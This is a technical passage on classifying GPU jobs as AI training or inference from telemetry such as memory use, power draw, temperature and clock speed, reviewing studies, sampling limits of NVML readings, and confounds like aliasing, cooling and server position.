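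Low readings are therefore more useful than high ones. A GPU with 10 GB in use can't be holding a complete 16-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model. It also can't be training more than about 600 million parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, unless the job shards its state or keeps some of it elsewhere. A reading of 75 GB out of 80 could come from almost any job, including a small model served by vLLM with default settings.

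### A label for a configuration

Once a job is running steadily, its memory use barely changes. Training repeats the same operations on batches of the same size, so PyTorch can reuse the memory blocks it already holds at each step. According to PyTorch's documentation, many deep-learning models repeatedly make memory requests of the same size. Serving engines reserve their cache once. TensorRT-LLM also fixes the memory for activations when it builds the engine, based on the largest batch and prompt the user declares. NVIDIA notes that declaring a maximum batch of 32 when 2 would be enough uses almost 16 times the activation memory, however small the actual requests are.

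A signal that stays flat throughout a window gives a classifier only one piece of information, its level. Rahman and Tajdari compute 13 summary statistics for each signal. For a flat signal, seven of these (the mean, minimum, maximum and four percentiles) equal that level, and the four that measure spread equal zero. The other two, skew and kurtosis, are undefined because they involve dividing by the spread. Autocorrelation is undefined for the same reason.

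The amount of memory a job uses can be very specific to that job. If memory moves in steps of 2 MB, an 80 GB GPU has around 40,000 possible levels, and the level a job settles at depends on the network, batch size, number format, sharding and software version. A script that a user runs every night will probably settle at nearly the same level each time, so an operator can use the level almost as a unique identifier for jobs that have run before. Memory used also adds information that the activity counters don't provide, since it had little correlation with them on SuperCloud.

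A rule based on the exact memory use of known jobs may be of little help in classifying others. Suppose an operator trains a decision tree on labelled jobs from 80 GB GPUs, and all the chat services among them run vLLM 0.18.1 with its default memory setting of 90%. These services use about 72 GB, so the tree may learn to label any job using 71 to 73 GB as inference. If the customers then upgrade to the version with the 92% default, their services will use about 73.6 GB and fall outside that range, although their work hasn't changed. The tree would also mislabel a new training job that needs 72 GB as inference.

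Grouping the test data by run doesn't necessarily catch this mistake. If the operator has ten runs of every configuration, the training set contains runs nearly identical to the test runs, with the same memory level, and the classifier scores well by matching them. The operator would have to hold out whole configurations or models instead. Dropping the memory level, as Rahman and Tajdari did for their second stage, avoids the problem, but an operator whose users mostly rerun known jobs has less reason to drop it.

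### The first seconds

The way memory use rises at the start of a job may be better evidence of training than the level it reaches. In a hypothetical example, two users each run the 7-billion-parameter model on an H200, which has 141 GB of memory. One trains it in PyTorch with a batch that needs 15 GB of activations, and the other serves it with the version of vLLM that takes 92% of the memory. The training job creates its 32-bit copy of the weights when it loads the model and Adam's running averages at the first optimizer update.

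| Stage | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Model loaded | 42 GB | 14 GB |
| First forward pass, or warmup | 57 GB | slightly above 14 GB |
| First backward pass | up to 71 GB | – |
| Settled | 127 GB | 130 GB |

The final memory levels are within 3 GB of each other, but the training job's memory climbs in several steps as it creates gradients and optimizer state, while the server's makes one large jump when it reserves its cache. Rahman and Tajdari describe this kind of growth with three features: the absolute change in memory over the first 30 seconds, the percentage change over the same period, and the time until memory levels off. They added these features to their classifier together with more examples of inference, so their results don't isolate how much the features helped.

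This difference is probably unreliable. A training step may take less than a second, so a monitor that polls once a second could record the whole climb as one jump. Under JAX's defaults, both jobs would jump to 106 GB at the first operation. Memory use in PyTorch inference without a serving engine can keep growing well after the start, because a batch even slightly larger than any before it forces PyTorch to request new blocks of memory. A monitor started halfway through a run misses the initial rise entirely.

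The start of a job is a poor time to read the other signals. Tang and colleagues tested their classifiers on the first minute of each job, the middle minute and randomly chosen minutes, and nearly all of them did worst on the first. The best method scored 93% on the middle minute and 82% on the first. The researchers suspect that jobs spend the first minute loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every network. The classifiers were identifying network architectures, so the result doesn't test whether early memory growth separates training from inference. But it suggests using the first minute only for the memory features and taking the other signals from later in the run.

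### Free memory and used memory

Some monitors log free memory as well as used memory, and both are among the seven GPU signals in the SuperCloud data's architecture challenge. But each of the cluster's GPUs has 32 GB, so free memory is just 32 GB minus used memory, apart from a small amount that the driver may set aside.

Free memory adds features but almost nothing that a classifier can't learn from used memory. Tang and colleagues' best method summarized each minute by the variances and covariances of the seven signals, which makes 28 numbers. Seven of these involve free memory. If free and used memory sum exactly to a constant, their variances are equal, and each covariance of free memory is the negative of a number already computed for used memory. The seven numbers then add no information to the 21 from the other six signals. The duplication can also distort rankings of the signals,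 because the importance of the same information is split between two of them.

In a fleet with several kinds of GPU, adding free and used memory gives each card's total memory. This total doesn't change while a job runs, so the operator needs to record it only once.

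## Power draw

A job can hold the same amount of GPU memory for hours while its power draw changes many times a second. Power depends on how much of the chip is switching, so it can distinguish two jobs that both show 100% GPU utilization. Several studies have identified jobs from power alone with few errors, but mostly with instruments that sample thousands of times faster than NVML. NVML's power reading is usually an average, and on some GPUs that average leaves out most of the elapsed time.

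### Why power follows the work

A chip draws some power whatever it is doing, and the rest in proportion to its activity:

power = static power + activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Static power comes mostly from current that leaks through transistors that aren't switching. The second term is the power used to flip bits. Charging a wire of capacitance C to the supply voltage V draws a charge of CV from the supply, so it uses CV² of energy. Frequency is the number of clock cycles per second, and activity is the share of the chip's total capacitance that charges in an average cycle.

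A hypothetical GPU draws 80 W of static power and 620 W of switching power at full load. If activity halves, the total falls from 700 W to 390 W. If activity stays the same but voltage and frequency both fall by 10%, switching power falls to 0.9³, or 73%, of what it was, and the total is 532 W. The chip then works 10% more slowly but draws 24% less power. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPU's power controller lowers the SM clock and voltage together when a kernel isn't very compute-intensive. So memory-bound work tends to draw less power, both because the arithmetic units are less active and because the clock is lower.

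A program affects power draw mainly through how much of the GPU's circuitry it keeps active. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) describes a test program that runs a long chain of multiplications and additions on a chosen share of a GPU's SMs. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, power rose in roughly equal steps as the share went from 1% to 80%. The last step, to the whole chip, was smaller because the card reached its 420 W limit. GPU utilization would have been 100% at every level, since a kernel was always running.

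Power draw also depends on the data being processed. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a comparison of the H100 and H200, filled its benchmarks with random data to maximize power draw. Random numbers presumably flip more bits from one operation to the next than repeated ones do, which raises circuit activity without changing the program. Two runs of the same network on different data could therefore draw somewhat different amounts of power.

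Power draw also depends on the card and its settings. An idle RTX 5080 drew 22 W in tests by Rahman and Tajdari, while an idle MI300X, an AMD data-center GPU, draws about 170 W according to Jain and colleagues. Operators can also set a power limit. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* tested limits from 200 W to the rated 700 W. On a GPU limited to 400 W, every job heavy enough to reach the limit will read about 400 W, however much it would otherwise draw.

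### What the phases draw

The forward and backward passes of training are mostly large matrix multiplications, which keep the tensor cores busy and power high. The optimizer update moves a lot of data for very little arithmetic. For each parameter, Adam in mixed precision reads a 16-bit gradient and three 32-bit values (14 bytes), then writes back the three 32-bit values and a new 16-bit weight (another 14). It performs only about a dozen operations for those 28 bytes, so its arithmetic intensity is below 1 operation per byte, while the A100's balance point is well over 100.

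For a model with 1 billion parameters, the update moves 28 GB, which takes at least 18 milliseconds at the A100's peak memory bandwidth. The tensor cores are almost idle during that time, so power dips, but it stays above the idle level because the memory is running at full speed. In training across many GPUs, waiting for gradients from other GPUs can add a longer dip to each step.

Power draw also differs between the phases of language-model inference. Jain and colleagues recorded Llama 3.1 8B running on an MI300X. Reading the prompt took about one second and generating the answer took another 2.2 seconds, with very different power draw in the two phases. Token generation generally draws less power because it is memory-bound. A server that handles many requests at once mixes the two phases, so its power draw may not resemble either one.

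Inference can also draw high power, so high power alone doesn't show that a job is training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier measurements by Patel and colleagues in cloud data centers. Training clusters there left only about 3% of their power capacity unused at the peak, while inference clusters left about 21%. Individual inference servers also had high peaks, but at different times, whereas the power draw of the GPUs in a training job rises and falls together. An operator who can compare GPUs second by second would probably learn more from whether their power draw moves together than from how high any one GPU peaks.

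Training settings also affect power draw. Latif and colleagues, cited by Vercellino and colleagues, trained an image classifier and a language model on H100 nodes and found that batch size significantly changed power draw. The nodes peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below their rated 10.2 kW, so even heavy training doesn't necessarily reach a machine's limit.

Training seems to take about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes it recognizable. However, an operator sees only the power draw, without the token count. A GPU training on 1,000 tokens a second does about as much arithmetic as one reading prompts at 3,000 tokens a second, so the two would draw about the same power. The ratio therefore limits how much training a job can do with a given amount of energy, but it doesn't provide a wattage above which a job must be training.

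### Why a mean or a peak is not enough

Jain and colleagues compare the Llama recording with one of LSMS, a materials-physics program. Both have spikes above the GPU's *thermal design power* (TDP), its rated limit for sustained load, so the two programs would look alike by peak power alone. But Llama's spikes occur throughout the recording, while LSMS stays near idle most of the time, with occasional large bursts, because only its matrix inversions run on the GPU. They conclude that no single figure, whether mean, median or peak, is enough to characterize an application.

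Their alternative is to describe how the readings are distributed. They keep every reading of at least half the TDP, divide it by the TDP, and sort the results into narrow bins from 0.5 to 2.0. The share of readings in each bin becomes a list of numbers that a clustering program can compare between jobs. Three invented jobs on a GPU with a TDP of 700 W, with ten readings each, illustrate what this adds:

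| Job | Power readings | Mean | Readings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 420 W throughout | 420 W | all at 0.6 of TDP |
| Alternating | 700 W and 140 W in turn | 420 W | all at 1.0 of TDP |
| One long break | 700 W five times, then 140 W five times | 420 W | all at 1.0 of TDP |

The mean can't separate any of these jobs. The distribution separates the first from the other two, but it is the same for the alternating job and the one with a long break because it doesn't reflect the order of the readings. Distinguishing a regular cycle from a single interruption requires a feature that depends on order, such as autocorrelation.

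Minos predicts how a program will respond to a limit on its clock speed, rather than identifying the kind of job. Its mean error for power was 4% across 18 programs from graph analysis, scientific computing and machine learning. It makes these predictions by grouping programs from different fields that have similar power profiles. Because programs from different fields can have similar profiles, the distribution of power readings alone may not reveal what kind of job is running.

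### What the NVML reading measures

NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference for NVML's functions, defines the power reading as the draw of the GPU and its associated circuitry, such as memory. The standard function returns instantaneous power on generations before Ampere and on the GA100, the chip inside the A100. On other GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards, it returns an average over one second. Monitoring software can also request either value by name. The reference gives an accuracy of ±5% only for Fermi and Kepler, two generations from the early 2010s.

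Yang and colleagues tested the readings on more than 70 GPUs, using a load that switches between high and low power in a square wave with an adjustable period. They first ran a fast wave and timed how long each reported value lasted before it changed, which was 20 milliseconds on a V100 and about 100 on an A100. Then they set the wave's period equal to this update period. The RTX 3090's readings stayed halfway between high and low, as expected if each one averages over the whole period. The A100's readings swung up and down, so each one covered only part of the period. A model of the averaging process reproduced the A100's readings best with a window of 25 milliseconds.

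| GPU and reading | New value every | Each value covers | Share of time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, instantaneous | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, default | 100 ms | last second | unclear |
| GH200, instantaneous | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |

An A100's power reading covers only a quarter of the time, so activity during the other three-quarters doesn't affect it. In one demonstration, a program ran the same kernel four times within 325 milliseconds, and the reported power ranged from 80 W to 200 W.

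The accuracy of the H100's default power reading depends on how the GPU calculates the average. Yang and colleagues describe the average, for GPUs in general, as a running average of the instantaneous reading. If the H100 works that way, its one-second figure combines ten 25-millisecond samples and misses three-quarters of the second. The samples would probably be representative of irregular work, but a load that repeats exactly ten times a second could make the reading badly wrong, because every sample would fall on the same part of the cycle.

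Polling once a second makes the coverage much worse on an A100. The log then contains one 25-millisecond sample per second, or 2.5% of the time. Suppose a training job has a step of 1.05 seconds, with 350 W for the first 70% of each step and 150 W for the rest. Two monitors that each poll once a second would record the following:

| Type of reading | Recorded power | Apparent cycle |
|---|---|---|
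| 25 ms sample (A100) | about 15 readings of 350 W, then about 6 of 150 W | 21 s |
| Average over the full second | between 287 W and 297 W | 21 s |

Neither log shows the real 1.05-second cycle. Each one-second poll arrives slightly earlier in the step than the last, which produces a false 21-second cycle, an effect called *aliasing*. The false cycle is regular, so it might be useful to a classifier, but small changes in step length alter it greatly. With a step of 1.02 seconds it would last 51 seconds, and with a step of exactly one second both logs would be flat. The one-second average also reduces a 200 W swing to 10 W.

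Short dips are even harder to detect. If the 18-millisecond optimizer update lowers power by 150 W, it lowers a one-second average by less than 3 W. With one update per second and an A100 polled once a second, about 4% of readings would include some part of the dip.

Polling power faster helps up to about ten readings a second, after which it mostly collects repeats. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external power meter, notes that even the instantaneous reading on NVIDIA GPUs changes only about that often. NVML also keeps a running total of energy in millijoules. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used this counter as its main measure because one-second averages can't resolve short stretches of token generation or the gaps between GPU and CPU work. Dividing the difference between two energy readings by the time between them gives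 mean power for exactly that interval. A monitor could read the energy counter every second as easily as it reads power, but the result would still be a one-second average.

Yang and colleagues compared the power reported by cards with readings from an external meter and found an error of roughly ±5% of the true value. NVIDIA's documentation for nvidia-smi stated a flat ±5 W at the time, but a 5% error at 700 W is 35 W. On any one card, the relationship between reported and true power was almost perfectly linear, so an operator can compare two jobs on the same card with some confidence. Readings from two cards of the same model can differ by several percent for the same job.

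Proportional sensor error favors shape features over level features. If a card reads 4% high, its mean power, maximum power and standard deviation are all 4% high, but its relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) and autocorrelation don't change.

Yang and colleagues found that the instantaneous power reading on the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, responded to work on either processor, so a busy CPU could look like a busy GPU. NVIDIA also offers a power-smoothing feature for large data centers, where thousands of GPUs whose power draw rises and falls together can strain the electricity supply. The feature sets a floor for power and limits how quickly power can rise or fall. With a ceiling of 1,000 W and a floor of 50%, a training job that would otherwise drop to 300 W between steps would drop only to 500 W. Smoothing therefore weakens the regular rise and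 fall in power that might identify training.

### A check at the wall socket

Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with an ordinary smart plug. They ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 and recorded both figures once a second, matching them to within a fraction of a second. Thirteen of the workloads were ordinary ones, including an idle baseline, training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and rendering. Over 3,698 paired readings from these, the best-fitting line was:

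wall power = 0.97 × NVML power + 76 W

R squared was 0.80, so the line explains four-fifths of the variation in wall power. The typical error was 38 W.

The slope of 0.97 means that when NVML reported an extra 100 W, the plug showed about 97 W more. This is good evidence that the NVML reading tracks real consumption on average. A slope below 1 is slightly surprising because a computer's power supply loses some energy as heat, so power at the wall should rise by more than the power the GPU receives. Small timing mismatches between the two instruments could explain it, because noise in the NVML figures tends to flatten a fitted line.

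The 76 W is what the rest of the computer draws while it is working. At idle, the line predicts 97 W, but the plug showed only 48 W. The CPU does more when a job is running, and NVML's GPU reading on this card doesn't include the power that takes. The CPU may also account for much of the unexplained fifth of the variation.

The check covers one consumer card and uses a smart plug read once a second. These readings can confirm that NVML reports the right average power, but they can't show whether NVML missed a 20-millisecond dip, because they would miss it too.

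### Identifying jobs from power alone

Gargiulo and Kulp used a much faster instrument, the clamp-on probe that records current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings on a single H200. The recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, including the idle GPU, and seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update.

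The classifier used 30 features, most of which describe the frequencies present in the current. None depends on the absolute size of the signal, so the classifier couldn't learn that training draws more power than inference, or that a particular model draws a particular amount. It still separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.955 on models absent from its training data. This is strong evidence that the variation in a GPU's current is enough to identify the kind of job, at least on one GPU.

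The recording conditions were favorable. Each workload ran in a continuous loop with the GPU to itself, and Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. A large training job with a ten-second step would often go five seconds without an update. They found the update to be the most recognizable part of training, so accuracy would probably be lower on windows that miss it.

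Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a model to recognize the work an operator says the GPU will do and flag anything else, rather than to recognize AI training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 at about 200,000 samples a second. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. All the AI jobs used the same small, 168-million-parameter language model, so differences between networks can't account for the results.

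The method is an *isolation forest*. Each of its trees splits the example windows at random until every window is separate. A window unlike the rest tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so the fewer splits a new window needs, the less it resembles the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of windows from a separate recording of declared work exceeded it. On recordings from another day, the model wrongly flagged 0.6% of token-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows. It flagged all the ordinary training, although its examples had included no training.

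For continuous monitoring, Kimpson required three of five consecutive windows to be flagged before raising an alarm. This rule gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate per GPU would produce too many false alarms in a data center with thousands of GPUs, although a longer test would be needed to pin it down.

The approach depends on a complete record of the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the examples, the model flagged every window of it. When the record contained only token generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. An operator would notice either mistake at once. A subtler mistake was to leave idle time out of the examples but include it when setting the threshold. The unfamiliar idle windows pushed the threshold so high that the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, and it raised no false alarms to reveal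 the problem.

### From fast probes to one reading a second

These two studies establish that a GPU's current carries the information, but not that the information survives in an NVML reading taken once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp tested slower sampling, and their classifier lost little accuracy when they thinned the recordings by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 samples a second. They found that most of the frequency content of AI jobs lies below about 20,000 cycles a second. That sampling rate is just enough to capture it, because a recording can follow cycles up to half its sampling rate. One sample a second is about 39,000 times slower.

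The probes in both studies also can't measure steady current. They respond only to changes faster than about 34 cycles a second, so a constant 200 W and a constant 600 W would give the same reading.

| Measurement | Samples per second | Cycles per second it can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, full rate | 10,000,000 | 34 to 5,000,000 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, thinned | about 39,000 | 34 to about 20,000 |
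| Kimpson | about 200,000 | 34 to about 100,000 |
| NVML, every new instantaneous value | about 10 | 0 to 5 |
| NVML, once a second | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

The ranges for the probes and NVML don't overlap. The probes can still detect slow changes indirectly, because the fast ripple in the current gets stronger or weaker as the job changes phase. Kimpson measured the strength of this ripple every two milliseconds and used it in some of the features, so the probe can pick up a training step that repeats once a second. NVML has no comparable way to recover the ripple.

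NVML reports the average level of power, which the probes lack, and that level can help distinguish AI from other work. NVML readings might therefore do better than the probes did, though they might also do worse. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reached 98% accuracy at one reading a second, which shows that a slow monitor can work. But it used eight other signals besides power, and finding out how much of the accuracy depends on power would require testing the classifier without it.

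*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, is closer to an operator's situation because it uses power telemetry from the GPU, although at a high sampling rate. Its one-class verifier reverses the roles in Kimpson's by learning from examples of training runs and checking whether a new job resembles them. The examples were all training runs of Llama models. The verifier placed training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, close to these examples, and inference and ResNet-50 training farther away.

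BERT ended up nearer the boundary, which makes sense because it is built from the same kind of layers as Llama and Qwen but learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The power signal seems to reflect the degree of similarity between computations. An operator who wanted to detect only the training of models like Llama would have to decide how much a job can differ from the examples and still count, and some ordinary training, such as BERT's, will fall close to whatever line they draw.

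Vercellino and colleagues have published NVML power recordings from H100s, taken ten times a second, that cover the fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter language model, the training of an image generator, and language-model inference. Training one classifier on the full recordings and another on every tenth reading would show how much accuracy is lost by logging power only once a second. Three kinds of job are too few to estimate accuracy on a real cluster, but enough to show whether the difference between training and inference largely disappears at the slower rate.

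## Temperature and clock speed

Nearly all the electricity a GPU uses ends up as heat, so an operator who logs power already has most of what temperature can reveal about a job. Temperature lags behind power, smoothing out fast changes, and also depends on factors unrelated to the job, such as where the GPU sits in its server. Clock speed is constant for many jobs but can become informative when a job reaches the GPU's power limit.

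### A slow copy of power

The simplest thermal model treats the GPU as one lump of material that power heats and the surrounding air cools:

C dT/dt = P − (T − Ta) / R

P is power draw, T is the GPU's temperature and Ta is the air temperature. C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the GPU by one degree. R is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees each watt eventually adds to the temperature. *ETCInfer* (2026), which describes a scheduler for inference jobs, uses a model of this kind and treats heat output as roughly equal to board power. In *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers*, AlShaikh Saleh, Chawla and colleagues (2026) say that nearly 99% of the electricity becomes heat.

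At constant power, the temperature settles at Ta + RP. It covers 63% of the distance in a time τ = RC, the *time constant*. If power instead swings smoothly by A watts either side of its average, f times a second, the temperature swings either side of its own average by

A × R / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

The table applies this to a power swing of ±100 W, using illustrative values of τ = 20 seconds and R = 0.1 °C per watt.

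| Length of one power cycle | Temperature swing either way |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.08 °C |
| 10 seconds | 0.8 °C |
| 30 seconds | 2.3 °C |
| 2 minutes | 6.9 °C |
| 10 minutes | 9.8 °C |

NVML reports temperature in whole degrees, so a training cycle that repeats every second doesn't show up in the readings. A two-minute cycle is easy to see in a long log, but a 30-second window would mostly show just a rise or a fall.

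An operator could in principle rearrange the equation to calculate power from temperature, but rounding in the temperature readings can cause large errors. With these constants, C is 200 joules per degree, so if rounding alone produces a one-degree change between readings a second apart, the power estimate shifts by 200 W.

Unlike an A100's power reading, which misses most of each second, temperature responds to all the energy the GPU uses. After several minutes of steady work at constant air temperature, a one-degree change in GPU temperature would correspond to about 10 W of average power, so temperature could provide a rough check on whether the power samples were representative.

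The illustrative constants seem to be about the right size. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) reports fitting the same model to an Apple M5 laptop chip under continuous load, with an error below 1 °C. The time constant was 20 seconds for one workload and 45 seconds for another. The resistance was about 3 °C per watt, which suits a laptop chip but is far too high for a 700 W GPU, because it would imply a temperature about 2,000 °C above the room's.

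*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements that allow a rough estimate of thermal resistance in data-center hardware. The researchers ran a large matrix multiplication on V100s, most of which drew close to 300 W. The median GPU reached 66 °C on an air-cooled cluster and 46 °C on a water-cooled one. If the air arrived at 25 °C and the water at 20 °C (both guesses), the resistances were about 0.14 and 0.09 °C per watt.

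Constants fitted to a whole cluster are no substitute for constants measured on individual GPUs. AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues fitted a similar model to SuperCloud's combined readings at one-minute steps, and their values imply a time constant of about three hours. An operator can get better constants from step-load tests. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used these tests in *HeatCache* to calibrate a thermal model of water-cooled RTX 4090s. In the simplest version, the operator lets a GPU idle, switches on a constant load and fits the temperature curve. The final temperature rise divided by the added power gives R, and the time to reach 63% of that rise gives τ.

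### What else moves the temperature

Room air has the most direct effect because each extra degree in the room adds a degree to the GPU. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) models GPU temperature with cooling air at 24 °C and at 27 °C. With R = 0.1, that three-degree difference raises GPU temperature as much as an extra 30 W of work. Room temperatures can vary much more. Lu and colleagues describe operators raising the room temperature to save electricity, and they tested their own system at settings from 18 to 48 °C.

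Cooling design changes both how hot a GPU gets and how much GPUs differ. Sinha and colleagues ran the same kind of matrix multiplication on several clusters:

| Cluster | GPU | Cooling | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longhorn | V100 | Air | Median 66 °C, spread of more than 30 °C |
| Summit | V100 | Water | 40 to 62 °C |
| Vortex | V100 | Water | Median 46 °C, middle half within 10 °C |
| Frontera | RTX 5000 | Mineral oil | Median 76 °C, middle half within 4 °C |

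On Longhorn, GPUs of the same model running the same program differed by more than 30 °C. With R = 0.1, power would have to differ by 300 W, a V100's entire power limit, to have that effect. Liquid cooling narrows the spread but makes temperature respond more slowly. Each of Lu and colleagues' cooling loops holds 600 mL of water, which takes about 2,500 joules to warm by one degree, over ten times as much as the illustrative GPU takes. The water would keep warming for minutes after the chip had responded to a new load.

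A GPU's temperature also depends on its position in the server. Go, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, measured servers in which air flows from front to back past eight H200s. The rear GPUs, which receive air already warmed by the front ones, ran up to 27% hotter in degrees Celsius. The imbalance was present even at idle and persisted throughout training. Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, found a 9% temperature difference between two positions in four-GPU nodes at full power. They suggest that GPUs side by side draw in each other's hot air. If so, a GPU's temperature depends partly on its neighbor's job.

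The GPU also retains heat from the previous job. Suppose a 600 W job ends on the illustrative GPU and a 200 W job starts immediately. The GPU starts 40 °C above the temperature it will settle at under the new job. It is still 9 °C above that temperature after 30 seconds, and its average over the first 30-second window is 21 °C too high. A classifier could also mistake the falling temperature for a sign that the new job is finishing.

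Temperature can still give some indication of the type of job. Go and colleagues found that, on their H200s, language-model inference ran cooler on average than training, though peak temperatures stayed high. Fine-tuning with LoRA also ran cooler than full training, so a low temperature doesn't rule out training.

### Learning the machine instead of the job

These influences become a serious problem when they correlate with job type. Suppose a company runs inference for its chat service on the front four GPUs of each server and trains models on the rear four. A classifier given temperature readings can separate the two almost perfectly by learning which GPUs run hot. If the scheduler later moves training to the front GPUs, the classifier may label it as inference.

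Time of day can have a similar effect. If users test models in the afternoon and leave training running overnight, when the room is three degrees cooler, then cool air predicts training. Chu and colleagues studied a cluster where machine-learning jobs failed mostly between 8 am and 5 pm. This suggests the mix of jobs changed with the hour, perhaps because people were debugging during working hours.

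As with memory levels, grouping the test data by run isn't enough, and the operator would need to hold out whole servers and whole periods. Subtracting the incoming air temperature or the GPU's idle temperature beforehand removes part of the difference between servers and periods. Using only the change in temperature within a window also removes constant offsets, but heat left over from the previous job still affects that change.

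In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) took some of these precautions when they recorded eight workloads on one workstation. They interleaved the workloads, left at least 30 seconds between recordings and repeated the collection in a second session. But they list thermal drift and clock history as remaining confounds, and the illustrative GPU would still have 22% of its excess heat after 30 seconds. With only one machine, they couldn't test whether their classifier worked on another.

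### When memory temperature adds something

SuperCloud also logs the temperature of the GPU's memory. A memory-bound job should heat the memory more, relative to the computing units, than a compute-bound job that draws the same total power. The difference between the two temperatures is therefore probably the useful feature, and it also cancels much of the effect of room air.

That difference may be small because the memory and the GPU chip heat each other. In the model that AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues fitted to SuperCloud, heat passes between GPU and memory over three times as easily as from either one to the air. In a steady state, this shrinks the temperature gap to about an eighth of what it would be without the exchange. The model describes the whole cluster, so the exact figure may not hold for a single card. Still, a gap of a degree or two would be hard to measure with whole-degree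 readings. Memory temperature is most likely to help in long, steady jobs when there is no better measure of memory traffic.

### GPUs at their temperature limit

Chu and colleagues compared machine-learning jobs with generic ones on Lisa, a Dutch national cluster of 338 nodes, 51 of them with GPUs. They combined about ten months of job records with five months of node readings, taken every 30 seconds in 2022.

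| | Machine-learning jobs | Generic jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions | 9% | 91% |
| Share of running time | 17% | 83% |
| Share of energy | 39% | 61% |
| Median running time | 6.5 minutes | 24 seconds |

The energy gap between machine learning and generic jobs mostly reflects the hardware they ran on. More than 90% of the jobs on the GPU nodes were machine learning, while generic work ran mainly on nodes without GPUs. A typical GPU node on Lisa has processors rated at 1,330 W in total, compared with 125 W for a CPU-only node. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether power or temperature would separate machine learning from a physics simulation on the same GPU.

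Chu and colleagues also found that GPUs spent 17.4% of the time above 90% of their maximum allowed temperature. The cooling system was designed to remove 5,500 W from each rack, but the GPUs in a typical GPU rack were rated at 5,600 W and the CPUs at another 1,050 W. A GPU at its temperature limit slows down to avoid overheating, so its temperature levels off near the limit for any sufficiently heavy job. Differences between heavy jobs may then show up in clock speed instead.

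### How a GPU sets its clocks

By default, a GPU raises its SM clock as far as its power and temperature limits permit. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* lists reasons the clock may be lower. The GPU may have nothing to run, or a higher clock might push it past its power limit. The chip or its memory may be too hot, or an administrator may have set the clock. The GPU may also belong to a group whose members all run at the speed of the slowest. The hardware cuts the clock by half or more in an emergency, such as extreme heat or a signal from the power supply.

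Sinha and colleagues recorded this process on Vortex. When a matrix multiplication started, the SM clock rose until power reached 300 W, then dropped until power stayed below the limit. Most programs they tested on Longhorn never triggered it:

| Program on a V100 | Usual SM clock |
|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication | 1,300 to 1,440 MHz |
| Training an image classifier (ResNet-50) | 1,530 MHz |
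| Training a language model (BERT) | 1,530 MHz |
| Molecular dynamics (LAMMPS) | 1,530 MHz |
| Graph analysis (PageRank) | 1,530 MHz |

The maximum is 1,530 MHz, so the SM clock can't distinguish training from molecular dynamics here. On the GPUs that Jain and colleagues describe, less compute-intensive kernels run at lower clocks, so a rule that works on one GPU model may fail on another.

The memory clock usually carries less information. GPUs typically support only a few memory frequencies because each change requires recalibrating the connection to the memory. Many cards use one frequency for all workloads and perhaps a lower one at idle. In a mixed fleet, the memory clock mostly identifies the GPU model, which gives a classifier another way to learn to recognize the machine instead of the job.

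### When the SM clock carries information

A drop in the SM clock can show that a GPU is idle, but GPU utilization usually shows that already. The clock is more useful when a job runs at the power limit, because power then stays constant and the clock changes instead.

Suppose the earlier hypothetical GPU, with 80 W of static power, has a power limit of 700 W and a maximum clock of 1,980 MHz. Without the limit, one job would draw 800 W and another 900 W. If voltage again falls in proportion to frequency, the GPU would run the lighter job at about 1,880 MHz and the heavier one at about 1,800 MHz. Both jobs would draw 700 W, so only the clock speed would distinguish them.

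This 4% difference is smaller than the variation between chips. On Vortex, two V100s ran the same program at the same temperature and nearly the same power, but one settled at 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz. An operator could compare jobs on one GPU by clock speed, but a threshold for the whole fleet would partly sort chips by manufacturing quality.

Training settings also affect clock speed, and the same change can raise or lower it depending on how the job is split across GPUs. Go and colleagues varied the size of the microbatch, the part of a batch that a GPU processes at once. In jobs that split each layer across many GPUs, larger microbatches raised peak power, which lowered the clock speed. In jobs that gave each GPU its own group of layers, larger microbatches raised the average clock speed because GPUs spent more time waiting for one another.

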